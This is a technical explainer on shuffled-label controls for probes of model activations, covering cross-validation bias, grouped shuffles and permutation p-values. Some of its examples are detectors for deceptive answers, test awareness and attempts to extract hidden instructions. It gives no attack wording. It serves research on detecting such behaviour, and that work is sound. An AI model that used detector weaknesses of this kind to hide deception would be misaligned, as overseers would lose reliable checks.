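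*Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing* uses identical cross-validation splits for real and shuffled labels to make the comparison fair. This is fair if the splits don't depend on the labels. But if the researcher balanced the folds using the real labels, the same folds will usually be unbalanced after a shuffle, which can push the control scores below 0.5.

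### A case with 100 examples and 8,192 dimensions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied the procedure to a dataset so small that the check was necessary. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values models usually learn, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. A panel of other models judged, by majority, that Llama answered 58 of them and responded to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The probe had to predict which Llama would do from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

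With 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, such a probe can fit any labels perfectly. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored it by five-fold cross-validation and chose the weight penalty by a second cross-validation inside the training folds. This is called nested cross-validation, and it meant that the examples used to score the probe had no influence on any choice about it. Jalal-Kamali then reran the whole procedure, which involved no feature selection, with shuffled labels 200 times at each of 20 layers, for a total of 4,000 nested cross-validations.

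The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5 despite the uneven split. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards. From layer 16 onwards, the real-label score was higher than all 200 shuffled-label scores at the same layer. Overfitting and luck are therefore poor explanations for the high scores in the later layers, even though the peak of 0.866 is the highest of 20 scores.

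Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether the probe detects Llama's coming decision or only the kind of request. Jalal-Kamali tested this by training the same kind of probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that had written none of the responses. It reached 0.72, presumably because some requests are more ambiguous than others and any competent model's activations reflect this. The larger model's 14-point advantage is better evidence about its own behaviour than its score's distance from 0.5, though Jalal-Kamali concedes that part of the advantage may come from a more detailed reading of the prompt. Stronger evidence came from an intervention that pushed the activations towards the average for clarifying questions, which raised the share of such questions on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%.

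### Three ways to shuffle

The procedure above shuffles all the labels and retrains the probe. Researchers also take shortcuts, either shuffling only the training labels or keeping the trained probe and shuffling only the evaluation labels.

Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compare retraining the classifier with keeping it fixed. They consider testing whether two groups of data differ by training a classifier on half the data and measuring its accuracy on the other half. Keeping the classifier and shuffling only the evaluation labels tests whether that particular classifier's accuracy differs from chance. Shuffling all the labels and retraining tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier whose accuracy differs from chance. They prefer retraining because the shuffle should cover training as well as evaluation, but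 they call the difference subtle and don't analyze it formally.

For a single test set that played no part in building the probe, the two methods produce essentially the same null distribution. A retrained probe has not seen the shuffled test labels either, so its AUROC varies in the same way as a fixed probe's. Retraining then takes a lot of computation and adds little. It is worth doing when the researcher uses cross-validation or suspects that information from the test labels has leaked into the probe. To check whether a finished deception detector works, shuffling the evaluation labels is the right test and takes very little computation.

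Training-only shuffles are common in brain imaging. The toolkit *MVPANI* shuffles the labels of the training samples, trains a classifier on the shuffled data, scores its predictions on the test samples and repeats this N times. This tests whether the score on the true test labels depends on training with correctly paired examples and labels. The control scores can be surprisingly extreme because the test set still contains the real pattern.

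If activations varied along a single line, with honest answers at one end and deceptive answers at the other, a probe trained on shuffled labels would still point one way or the other along that line, depending on the shuffle. Tested on the true labels, it would score 1 if it pointed the right way and 0 if it didn't, so about half the controls would match a perfect probe. Real activations vary in many directions, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever the true label accounts for much of their variation. The control is therefore hardest to beat where the signal is strongest. This makes a training-only shuffle a weak test, but it is still a fair one if the labels are unrelated to the activations.

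*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled only the training labels for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer to a medical question is correct. The control AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. It reached 0.622 at the best layer for one combination of model and writing style, while the real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770. A wide null distribution of the kind just described could explain the 0.622, and so could the choice of the best layer.

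| Labels shuffled | Probe retrained? | What the control tests | Control AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Can this procedure find anything that predicts the label? | Usually near 0.5; spread depends on the procedure |
| Training only | Yes | Does the correct pairing in training matter for the true test labels? | Can approach 0 or 1 if the true label dominates the activations |
| Evaluation only | No | Does this particular probe rank the test examples better than chance? | Centred on 0.5, with a known spread |

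### How widely chance scores spread

For fixed scores on one test set with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the standard deviation of AUROC under random labels is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

if there are no ties. Ties make it somewhat smaller.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 |
| 37 | 295 | 0.050 |
| 1,600 | 1,472 | 0.010 |

With 20 examples of each class, a probe that has learned nothing can easily score 0.6. The third row is the test set of AI agents' task records from the first section. It gives about the same precision as 66 examples of each class would, because the number of examples in the rarer class limits the precision, however many the other class has.

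The spread of the control scores can change how impressive a real score looks. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* reports three results for one network, each with 100 shuffles of the participants' labels. The network told Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with an AUROC of 0.670, only about 1.4 standard deviations above the control average of 0.517 (standard deviation 0.106). A three-way classification that included healthy people scored 0.805, lower than the 0.860 for Alzheimer's disease against healthy people, but it stands out more clearly from its controls, whose standard deviation was 0.068, compared with 0.114 for the Alzheimer's-against-healthy controls.

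Cross-validated scores often spread more widely than the formula suggests. The probes for different folds share most of their training examples, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications* (Pahikkala, Movahedi and colleagues, 2021) studies this for leave-pair-out cross-validation, which holds out one positive and one negative example at a time and trains on the rest. In its simulations, the null distributions for practical learning methods tended to be wider than those for fixed scores.

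A simple learner shows how this can happen. It has one number per example and learns only whether high values go with positive or negative labels. If a shuffle happens to create a clear trend, in either direction, the learner finds it whichever pair is held out, and AUROC is well above 0.5. If there is almost no trend, the choice of held-out pair can change the direction the learner picks. Removing a pair that fits an upward trend leaves a slight downward trend among the rest, so the learner gets that pair wrong, and AUROC falls well below 0.5. The average is still 0.5, but as Pahikkala and colleagues show, the distribution is far from bell-shaped. They also found that the distribution can be narrower than for fixed scores, as it is for a learner that uses its training data only as the seed for random predictions.

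Jalal-Kamali reports that every layer from 4 onwards scored above its shuffled-label controls, which implies that layer 0, at 0.63, did not. If the 100 predictions had behaved like independent coin tosses, balanced accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 0.05, and 0.63 would have been more than 2.5 standard deviations above chance. Unless the paper applied a very strict threshold, the shuffled scores at layer 0 must have been more spread out, or centred higher, than this calculation suggests.

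### Why the controls can centre below 0.5

The average score on shuffled labels can also shift. When a test fold contains more positives than usual, the training folds contain fewer, so the probe gives everything in that test fold a slightly lower score. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that this can bias performance estimates substantially downwards when the data contain little signal, and that it affects AUROC more, and more often, than the error rate.

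In an extreme case, the probe ignores the activations and outputs the share of positives in its training data. Suppose there are ten positives and ten negatives, and one example is held out at a time. Holding out a positive leaves 9 positives among the 19 training examples, so the held-out example scores 0.47, while holding out a negative leaves 10 and gives a score of 0.53. Every negative outranks every positive, so the AUROC over all 20 scores is 0.

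The bias comes from comparing scores across folds, because each fold is scored by a different probe. Balancing the classes in each fold reduces the bias, and computing AUROC within each fold and then averaging removes it. A researcher who pools the scores should compare the real AUROC with the AUROCs from shuffled labels rather than with 0.5, because the real AUROC may have the same bias.

### Controls that cannot fall below 0.5

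Some papers make the opposite shift themselves. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions or documents. The detector appends a fixed sentence to the user's message and feeds the probabilities the model assigns to that sentence's tokens into a small neural network. These are outputs rather than activations, but the control works the same way. For the shuffled-label control, the paper reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a control that scored 0.47 appears as 0.53.

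Folding the scores raises their average above 0.5 even when nothing is wrong. If the unfolded scores follow a bell curve around 0.5, the folded average is about 0.5 plus 0.8 standard deviations. That is about 0.546 with 50 test examples per class and 0.574 with 20. The test sets in *The Model's Tell* are large, so the effect is small. Its strictest test of attempts to extract hidden instructions has 1,600 attacks and 1,472 harmless messages, so the formula gives a folded average of about 0.508. Across the 11 models, the two versions of the detector averaged 0.507 and 0.514.

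Software can fold scores without the user noticing. By default, the R package pROC checks which group has the higher median and sets the direction of the comparison to match. Its manual page on RDocumentation advises setting the direction explicitly when randomizing data, because the results will otherwise be biased upwards. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* also covers this problem.

Folding would make sense if the researcher counted a reversed ranking as a success. A trained probe already has a direction, so a held-out AUROC of 0.4 is a failure and should remain 0.4 in the control distribution. Folding also hides whether the controls centred on 0.5, which is one of the main things a reader would check.

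### Memorization that the shuffle misses

The near-chance controls in Zhang, Dong and colleagues' paper are too weak to support their conclusion that the detector has not memorized specific samples and that nothing has contaminated the evaluation. They built their attacks by combining hidden prompts with 83 attack templates, and reserved 30% of the templates for testing. The training set for hidden instructions contains 6,512 attacks, so each template in it occurs more than 100 times on average, always with the label "attack". A detector could learn to recognize these templates and do well on any test set that reuses them. Shuffling gives copies of the same template different labels, so the detector has no consistent label to memorize for each template, and the control score falls to 0.5.

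One of their comparisons shows how large the effect can be. They tried a version of the detector without the added sentence, using the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input instead. On Llama 4 Scout, it reached an AUROC of 0.983 with familiar templates but only 0.557 with new ones. They did not run a shuffled-label control for this version, but it would almost certainly have scored near 0.5 and looked reassuring. The evidence that their main detector does better is its score of at least 0.944 on new templates and prompts for every model. A shuffle could detect this kind of memorization only if all copies of a template received the same random label, as in a control task.

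## Which labels may be swapped with which

Labels can come in clusters, as they do for prompts built from the same attack template or paraphrases of the same question. Whether a comparison with shuffled labels is fair then depends on which labels the shuffle may swap. Statisticians decide this by asking which labels are exchangeable.

Labels are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to the labels, any shuffled dataset was as likely to occur as the real one. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014) point out in *Permutation inference for the general linear model* that this is a weaker condition than independence. In a dataset built to have exactly 50 positives and 50 negatives, the labels are not independent, since any 99 of them determine the last. But every label is related to every other in the same way, so they can still be shuffled without restriction.

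### Twenty prompts with ten paraphrases each

Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, labels 10 positive and 10 negative, and builds a test set of 200 examples from ten paraphrases of each prompt, leaving out the originals. Each paraphrase has the same label as its prompt. Shuffling the 200 labels freely would give a typical prompt about six positive paraphrases and four negative ones. The original labeling could never produce that mix, because the researcher labels whole prompts.

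Shuffling labels across individual examples, without keeping paraphrases of a prompt together, makes the control scores vary too little. The effect is easiest to calculate if the probe gives all ten paraphrases of a prompt the same score. Each pair of one positive and one negative prompt then produces 100 identical comparisons, so the AUROC over 200 examples equals the AUROC over 20 prompts. With 10 prompts in each class, its standard deviation is 0.132 when labels are randomly assigned to whole prompts. Shuffling the labels of individual examples treats them as 100 independent examples in each class, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.041.

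An AUROC of 0.65 is then 3.7 standard deviations above chance under the free shuffle and 1.1 under a shuffle of the 20 prompt labels. If the researcher set the threshold at the top 5% of free-shuffle scores, it would be about 0.567, and a probe that had learned nothing would exceed it roughly three times in ten. Real paraphrases don't score identically, so the correct standard deviation lies between those of the two shuffles.

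Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, measured the effect on simulated health data, with 20 to 80 people and 8 to 30 similar records per person. The labels were unrelated to the records, and cross-validation kept each person's records together. A Mann–Whitney test, which is nearly equivalent to freely shuffling the labels of fixed scores, found a significant result in 70 to 80% of the datasets, where 5% would have been correct. (The test was presumably two-sided, so that it also counted AUROCs far below 0.5, since a one-sided test could hardly be wrong more than half the time.) The rate did not fall when there were more people. When Alve shuffled the labels among people and reran the whole analysis each time, the rate was between 2.5 and 10%, which is compatible with 5% given the 40 to 60 datasets per setting.

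Free shuffling can be valid even when the data come in groups. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated 36 people from nine families. Free shuffling gave the correct 5% of false positives when only the measurements, or only the variable under test, were correlated within families. When both were strongly correlated within families, the rate rose to about 10%, while a shuffle restricted by family structure kept it at 5%. So if a researcher samples ten answers to each prompt and labels every answer separately, a free shuffle may be fine, provided that answers to the same prompt are no more likely to share a label than answers to different prompts.

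They also reanalysed brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, body size was significantly associated with four small regions of the cortex, but none of these associations remained significant when the shuffle preserved family structure. In a simulation with the same families, restricting the shuffle reduced power by only about one percentage point, so the findings were probably false positives.

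### Paraphrases on both sides of the split

The calculation above assumed that none of the 20 prompts were in the probe's training data. Suppose the researcher instead uses five-fold cross-validation on the 200 examples and assigns paraphrases to folds at random. On average, about seven of the nine other paraphrases of a held-out example will be in the training set. The probe then only has to distinguish 20 prompts and learn a label for each, which is easy with thousands of dimensions.

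Shuffling the 20 prompt labels leaves this shortcut in place. If prompt 7 becomes positive, so do all its paraphrases in the training and test sets, and the control probe can memorize the new label and score close to 1. A free shuffle removes the shortcut, as it did for the attack templates, so the controls fall to about 0.5 and a score of 0.98 on the real labels looks like overwhelming evidence.

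| | Free shuffle of 200 labels | Shuffle of 20 prompt labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt kept in one fold | Controls around 0.5, spread too narrow | Controls around 0.5, correct spread |
| Paraphrases split across folds | Controls around 0.5, leak hidden | Controls close to 1, leak visible |

Medical researchers have run into the same problem with datasets that contain several records from the same patient. Alve credits Saeb and colleagues with showing that classifiers can learn to recognize the patient instead of the disease, and credits Chaibub Neto and colleagues with developing a permutation test that measures how much a classifier has done this.

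The shuffle only reveals the leak. To remove it, the researcher can keep all examples from the same prompt in one fold or average each group into a single example. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* averages each participant's recordings before shuffling, but averaging discards any differences within the group.

### What each shuffle tests

A restricted shuffle swaps labels only within groups, or moves whole groups together, to preserve known structure. Changing the restriction changes the null hypothesis.

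| Shuffle | What it preserves | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Size of each class | The activations are unrelated to the labels, and all labels are exchangeable |
| Swap within matched pairs | One positive and one negative per pair | The activations don't reveal which member of a pair is positive |
| Move the labels of whole groups | The label shared within a group | A group's activations are unrelated to its label |
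| Move whole sequences of labels | Order within each sequence, and the mix of labels at each position | A sequence's activations are unrelated to its own labels, beyond what position predicts |
| Shuffle within strata | The mix of labels at each value of a nuisance variable | Among examples with the same value, the activations are unrelated to the labels |

Swapping labels within pairs suits data like Bajwa and Poesio's, where each statement appears once after an honest system prompt and once after a deceptive one. Here a free shuffle errs in the opposite direction, because it spreads AUROC too widely. The two versions of a statement tend to get similar scores, so each positive is matched by a negative with a similar score, and a probe that has learned nothing will have an AUROC closer to 0.5 than the free shuffles do. A test based on free shuffles could therefore miss a small but consistent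 difference between the versions. Both versions also have to stay in the same fold. Otherwise, a probe that has memorized one version will tend to give the other the wrong label, which pushes AUROC below 0.5.

Some groups contain several labels in no fixed pattern. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained probes on 144 prompts from 18 scenarios to predict whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or addresses a different question. For each of 1,000 controls, they drew one remapping of the four labels per scenario and applied it to all of that scenario's prompts, so every "favours" in a scenario might become "challenges". Prompts in the same scenario that shared a label still share one, but a label no longer means the same thing from one scenario to the next. On each of three models, the real probes reached a balanced accuracy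 of about 0.66, where guessing gives 0.33, and beat these controls. Kong and Li did not change the labels of their 98 test prompts, so this is a training-only shuffle.

### Moving whole sequences

*Refit the Probe* trains small networks to track a running state and probes every layer for that state at each position. In one task, the state is the nesting depth of a string of brackets, from 0 to 10. Depth changes by one with each bracket, so neighbouring labels are strongly dependent. The controls therefore move all of a sequence's labels together to another sequence, with ten permutations spread over three trained copies of the network.

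| Task | Possible labels | Uniform guessing | Guessing from position | Average control accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a binary string | 2 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.4980 to 0.5020 |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 0.0909 | 0.2423 | 0.2415 to 0.2432 |
| Running product of permutations of three items | 6 | 0.1667 | 0.1771 | 0.1747 to 0.1788 |

For bracket depth, the controls score more than twice as well as uniform guessing, even though the shuffled labels are unrelated to the sequences, because position alone helps predict depth. The first bracket always opens, so the depth there is always 1, and depth is odd after an odd number of brackets and even after an even number. Shuffling whole sequences of labels preserves these regularities. In the permutation task, only the first few positions narrow down the answer, and in the parity task none do.

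With a restricted shuffle, a control average above chance need not indicate a fault, because it may reflect the structure that the shuffle preserves. Anyone who expected the bracket controls to average 0.09 would suspect a leak, and would attribute to the activations 15 points that come from position alone. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, since the real probes reached 1.000 on bracket depth.

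Sequences can be swapped only if they have the same length, as these do. Winkler and colleagues require this for any shuffle that moves whole blocks of observations. Conversations rarely have equal lengths, but that doesn't matter if each conversation has a single label, because the label can be copied to every example in the conversation. This is also why Alve's simulated people could have unequal numbers of records.

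### Two controls for position in a chain of thought

Shuffling labels within strata is useful when a nuisance variable predicts the label. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, that variable is position in a model's written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reasoned step by step through 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. The study then copied the activations at each token of the reasoning, one vector at a time, into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. A vector was labelled "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Averaged over the tasks, 17% of Llama's vectors and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

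A linear probe was trained to predict this label from a single vector. All vectors from a question stayed in the same fold, so the probe could not benefit from having seen other parts of the same reasoning. But the answer is recovered more often at earlier positions than at later ones, so a probe that estimated only the position would beat chance.

The study ran two controls against this. One gives all vectors at a position the same random label, drawn so that the overall share of recovering vectors stays the same. This is close to Hewitt and Liang's construction, with positions in place of word types. The other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, separately in each fold, so that every position keeps its true success rate but the successes go to random questions. These are the mean AUROCs over the 25 tasks:

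| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Control: one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Control: real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, one random label per position | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, shuffled within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The random-label-per-position control scores higher because position completely determines its labels, so a probe that could read positions perfectly and remember a label for each would reach 1. It therefore measures how well the probe can memorize positions when nothing else predicts the labels. The within-position shuffle keeps the real success rate at each position, so it measures how much position helps on the actual task, which is about 5 points of AUROC for Llama and 3 for Qwen. This control is more relevant to whether position explains the score, and it shows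 that position explains very little on average.

Position explains much more of the probe's score on some tasks than on others. Llama's probe for multistep arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.879, in the top third of the 25 tasks, but its within-position selectivity was the lowest, at 0.180, so the control reached about 0.70. The probe for evaluating Boolean expressions had the lowest AUROC, at 0.709, but a higher selectivity of 0.201. With an ordinary shuffle that ignores position, the controls would have scored 0.5, and arithmetic would have had much higher selectivity than Boolean expressions.

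Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The lowest value was 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the real probe scored only 0.524 and selectivity against the other control was slightly negative. A difference that small could easily be chance. The shuffle preserves success rates by position, but it breaks up the run of labels within each piece of reasoning, where neighbouring vectors are strongly correlated. The control scores would therefore probably vary too little to serve as a null distribution, and the study doesn't use them as one. The controls also use the weight penalty chosen for the real labels, which may lower their scores slightly.

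The study also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. Assigning a random label to each position does not work as a control in this test, because one task's random labels are unrelated to another's. The within-position controls still work. They scored 0.518 on transfer for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, leaving mean selectivities of 0.145 and 0.123.

Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two arithmetic tasks, than between tasks of different types. For Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.71 within types and 0.65 between them. To test this difference, the study shuffled the type labels among the 25 tasks rather than among the 600 train-test pairs, because pairs that share a task are not independent. None of the 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the observed one for either model.

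### When stratifying makes no difference

*From Seeds to Semantics* also shuffles labels within strata. It studies image generators that add no randomness after the initial noise. Its probes use that noise, or a half-finished image, to predict how a classifier will label the final image. The main control sorts the images into ten levels by the classifier's confidence and permutes the labels within each level, separately for the training, validation and test sets. The control probes averaged 76% accuracy on their shuffled training labels but scored 10.03% on held-out images, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%.

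These controls score at uniform chance because confidence does not predict the class. The study balances the classes within each confidence level and trains a separate probe for each level, so its restricted shuffle is equivalent to ten ordinary shuffles, one per level. Shuffling within length bins would have mattered more for Nguyen and colleagues' probe for test awareness, because prompt length alone predicted their labels somewhat better than chance.

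### The cost of restriction

A restricted shuffle allows fewer arrangements. With five matched pairs, each pair can stay as it is or swap, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, including the real one. The p-value of an exhaustive test is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real labels, so it can't be lower than 1/32, or about 0.031. With four pairs the minimum is 0.0625, so even a perfect probe can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

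Moving whole groups can restrict the assignments even more. If two of five groups are positive, there are only ten ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however many examples each group contains. The 20 prompts in the paraphrase example allow 184,756 assignments, so this limit isn't a problem there.

Restricting the shuffles can also make a real effect harder to detect. Winkler and colleagues simulated 15 independent observations, for which a free shuffle would have been valid, and then shuffled them as though they came in five groups of three. Swapping only within groups reduced the chance of detecting an effect from 48% to 35%, and moving whole groups reduced it from 45% to 38%. So it's worth restricting the shuffles in a small dataset only as far as its structure requires.

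Shuffling labels within a stratum has no effect if they are all the same, as in a length bin that contains only deceptive answers. If length separates the two classes completely, every bin is like this, so every control has the real labels and the real probe can't beat any control.

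## Judging the observed AUROC against the strongest control

Suppose a researcher has run m controls, using a shuffle that suits the data, and the probe trained on the real labels scored higher than all of them. This result is stronger evidence when m is larger, because a probe that has learned nothing would beat a single control half the time but would rarely beat all of a hundred.

### One chance in m + 1

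Suppose we train and test a probe on each of four lists of labels, one real and three shuffled. Under the null hypothesis, the real labels have no special connection with the activations. If the labels are exchangeable, nothing in the data distinguishes the real list from the shuffled ones. Each list is then equally likely to produce the highest score, so the real labels score highest one time in four.

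With m controls, the real probe would beat them all by chance with probability 1/(m + 1), so requiring it to beat the strongest control is a significance test at that level. The level is 0.25 for 3 controls, 0.048 for 20 and 0.0099 for 100. Jalal-Kamali's probes for Llama's clarifying questions beat all 200 controls at every layer from 16 onwards. At any one of those layers, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/201, or about 0.005.

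The argument uses only the order of the scores, so the control scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. This helps because cross-validated AUROCs can behave oddly. But the real and random labels must go through the same procedure. If a researcher tries several probe designs on the real labels and runs controls only for the best one, the real labels have had extra chances to get the highest score.

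### Counting the controls that do better

A probe can do well without beating every control. Let b be the number of controls that score at least as high as the real probe. Under the null hypothesis, the real score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so b is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other number up to m. The chance of a result at least as good as the one observed is the p-value:

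p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

With 100 controls, b = 4 gives a p-value of 0.0495 and b = 5 gives 0.0594. A probe can therefore pass at the 0.05 level even if four controls match or beat it.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, reach the same formula by a route that also explains a common mistake. Let p∞ be the share of controls that would score at least as high as the real probe if one could run infinitely many. Under the null hypothesis, p∞ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given p∞, b follows a binomial distribution, and averaging over all values of p∞ gives

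∫₀¹ C(m, b) p∞^b (1 − p∞)^(m − b) dp∞ = 1 / (m + 1)

where C(m, b) is the number of ways to choose b controls out of m. The answer is the same for every b.

Many researchers report b/m instead, because it is an unbiased estimate of p∞. But a test that uses an unbiased estimate in place of p∞ has the wrong error rate. Suppose p∞ is 0.08, so the score should not count as significant at 0.05. With 20 controls, b/m is 0.05 or less whenever at most one control reaches the real score, and that happens 52% of the time. Mistakes in the other direction, where a p∞ below 0.05 looks too high, are too rare to make up for this. At a chosen level α, the overall rate of false positives is

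(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. For α = 0.05 the rate is 0.095 with 20 controls, 0.059 with 100 and 0.051 with 1,000. So the mistake matters little in a single test with many shuffles, but with 20 it nearly doubles the false positives.

It also allows p-values of exactly zero. The blog post *Biased, as it should be* points out that zeros become more likely with fewer shuffles. A researcher who stopped after one shuffle would report p = 0 half the time with a useless probe. Zeros do most harm when someone runs many tests at once. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove them, because zero multiplied by 30,000 is still zero.

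The correct formula is old. According to Phipson and Smyth, Ronald Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming one would go through every arrangement. Meyer Dwass proposed drawing a random subset in 1957, and George Barnard suggested the related idea of simulating datasets in 1963. All three gave exact p-values. Phipson and Smyth attribute the habit of treating a p-value as something to estimate to the later success of the bootstrap and similar methods.

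### Why the real labels count as one of the shuffles

The two 1s in the formula add the real labelling to the list of shuffles. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) justifies this by saying that the observed arrangement, like the others, could have arisen under the null hypothesis. *Biased, as it should be* reports that the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso object to including the real score because it comes from the same distribution as the shuffled scores only if the null hypothesis is true. That is correct, but a p-value is by definition calculated assuming that the null hypothesis is true. If it is false, including the real score raises p by at most 1/(m + 1), which slightly reduces the test's power.

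Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, find a gap in Phipson and Smyth's proof. The proof treats the controls like datasets simulated independently from the null distribution, but shuffled datasets all reuse the same activations and labels. Hemerik and Goeman fill the gap with the fact that permutations form a group, which means that any shuffle can be undone and that one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle. Shuffling any shuffled version of the data therefore gives the same arrangements, with the same probabilities, as shuffling the original. The real labelling has no special status among the m + 1 lists, so the ranking argument works. Their theorem states that the false positive rate is then at most α.

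Some sensible-looking shuffles break this condition. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a researcher might worry that a shuffle that leaves 60 labels unchanged still contains some of the real signal, and so keep only shuffles that change exactly half the labels in each class. Every control then agrees with the real labels on exactly 50 examples, but two controls can agree with each other on more or fewer, so the real labelling can be told apart from the controls. Statisticians call these shuffles balanced permutations, and Hemerik and Goeman repeat a warning from Southworth and colleagues that they produce too many false positives.

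Ties, by contrast, make the test slightly too strict, because b includes controls that equal the real score. They are common on small test sets, where AUROC can take only a few values. Hemerik and Goeman show that breaking ties at random restores the exact error rate, but some results then depend on a random number.

The formula is also slightly too strict when the data allow few arrangements, because a random shuffle may then reproduce the real labels. In Phipson and Smyth's example, two groups of five can be arranged in 252 ways. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the real score, the exact p-value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. The difference is negligible for most probe datasets.

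### The control maximum rises with m

When researchers use the highest control score as the threshold for a good probe, that threshold tends to rise as they run more controls, because the highest of 1,000 random scores is usually higher than the highest of 20.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a convenient formula for the increase. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution lies on average about

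(0.2069 ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. That is 1.87 for 20 draws, 2.50 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A test set with 50 positives and 50 negatives has a null standard deviation of 0.058. If the control scores are roughly normal around 0.5, an observed AUROC of 0.65 fares as follows:

| Controls (m) | Level of the maximum rule | Expected control maximum | Chance that 0.65 beats every control | Expected threshold for the 0.05 level |
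|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 99% | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.61 | 91% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.65 | 61% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.69 | 1% | 0.60 |

The probe and the data are the same in every row. A researcher who runs 20 controls will probably find that the probe beats them all, and one who runs 1,000 will almost certainly find that it doesn't. But the second researcher has better evidence. About five of the 1,000 controls will typically reach 0.65, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, whereas the lowest p-value possible with 20 controls is about 0.048.

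The maximum also varies by chance. For 100 normal draws, its standard deviation is about 0.43 times that of a single draw, or 0.025 in this example. Two researchers who shuffle the same labels 100 times with different random seeds could easily get maxima that differ by 0.03.

### Why the margin is not an effect size

A paper might report that its probe beat the strongest control by 0.14. With the test set above, we would expect a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 to beat the strongest of 20 controls by that margin, but the strongest of 1,000 controls by only about 0.06. A reader who compared the two margins would think the probe tested against 20 controls was much better, even though the AUROCs were the same.

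The margin also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and is compared with 100 controls. With 20 examples in each class, the expected maximum control AUROC is 0.73, so the margin is 0.02. With the 1,600 attacks and 1,472 harmless messages that Zhang, Dong and colleagues used, the maximum would be about 0.53 and the margin 0.22, although the probe ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly in both cases. AUROC and its excess over the null mean are better measures than the margin of how well a probe separates the classes, since neither tends to rise or fall as m grows.

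A margin over the maximum also doesn't give a p-value. The control maximum of 0.622 in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* is the highest of 16 best-layer scores, one for each combination of model and writing style. The other 15 range from 0.497 to 0.612. Calculating a p-value requires the number of shuffles run for a particular model and writing style, and how many of them scored at least as high as the real labels did for that combination.

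### Fixing the level instead of using the maximum

To avoid a bar that keeps rising, the researcher can choose the significance level first and then find the control score that corresponds to it. Sort the m control scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The real probe passes if it scores above this value. Statisticians call a score defined by its place in the sorted list an order statistic, and the maximum is simply the last one. For 100 controls and α = 0.05, k is 96. A real score above the 96th control can have at most four controls at or above it, so this rule always agrees with p ≤ 0.05. With 20 controls, k is 20, and the threshold is the maximum itself. With 3 controls, k would be 4, so no threshold exists.

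*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the average of any order statistic of a normal sample, which can also be used to calculate the expected threshold. (In its formula, r counts down from the largest value, although the text describes it as counting up from the smallest.) In the example above, the expected threshold is about 0.60 for the 96th of 100 controls and almost the same for the 951st of 1,000. More controls make this threshold more precise without making the test stricter. Even with 100 controls, it varies about half as much between sets of shuffles as the maximum does.

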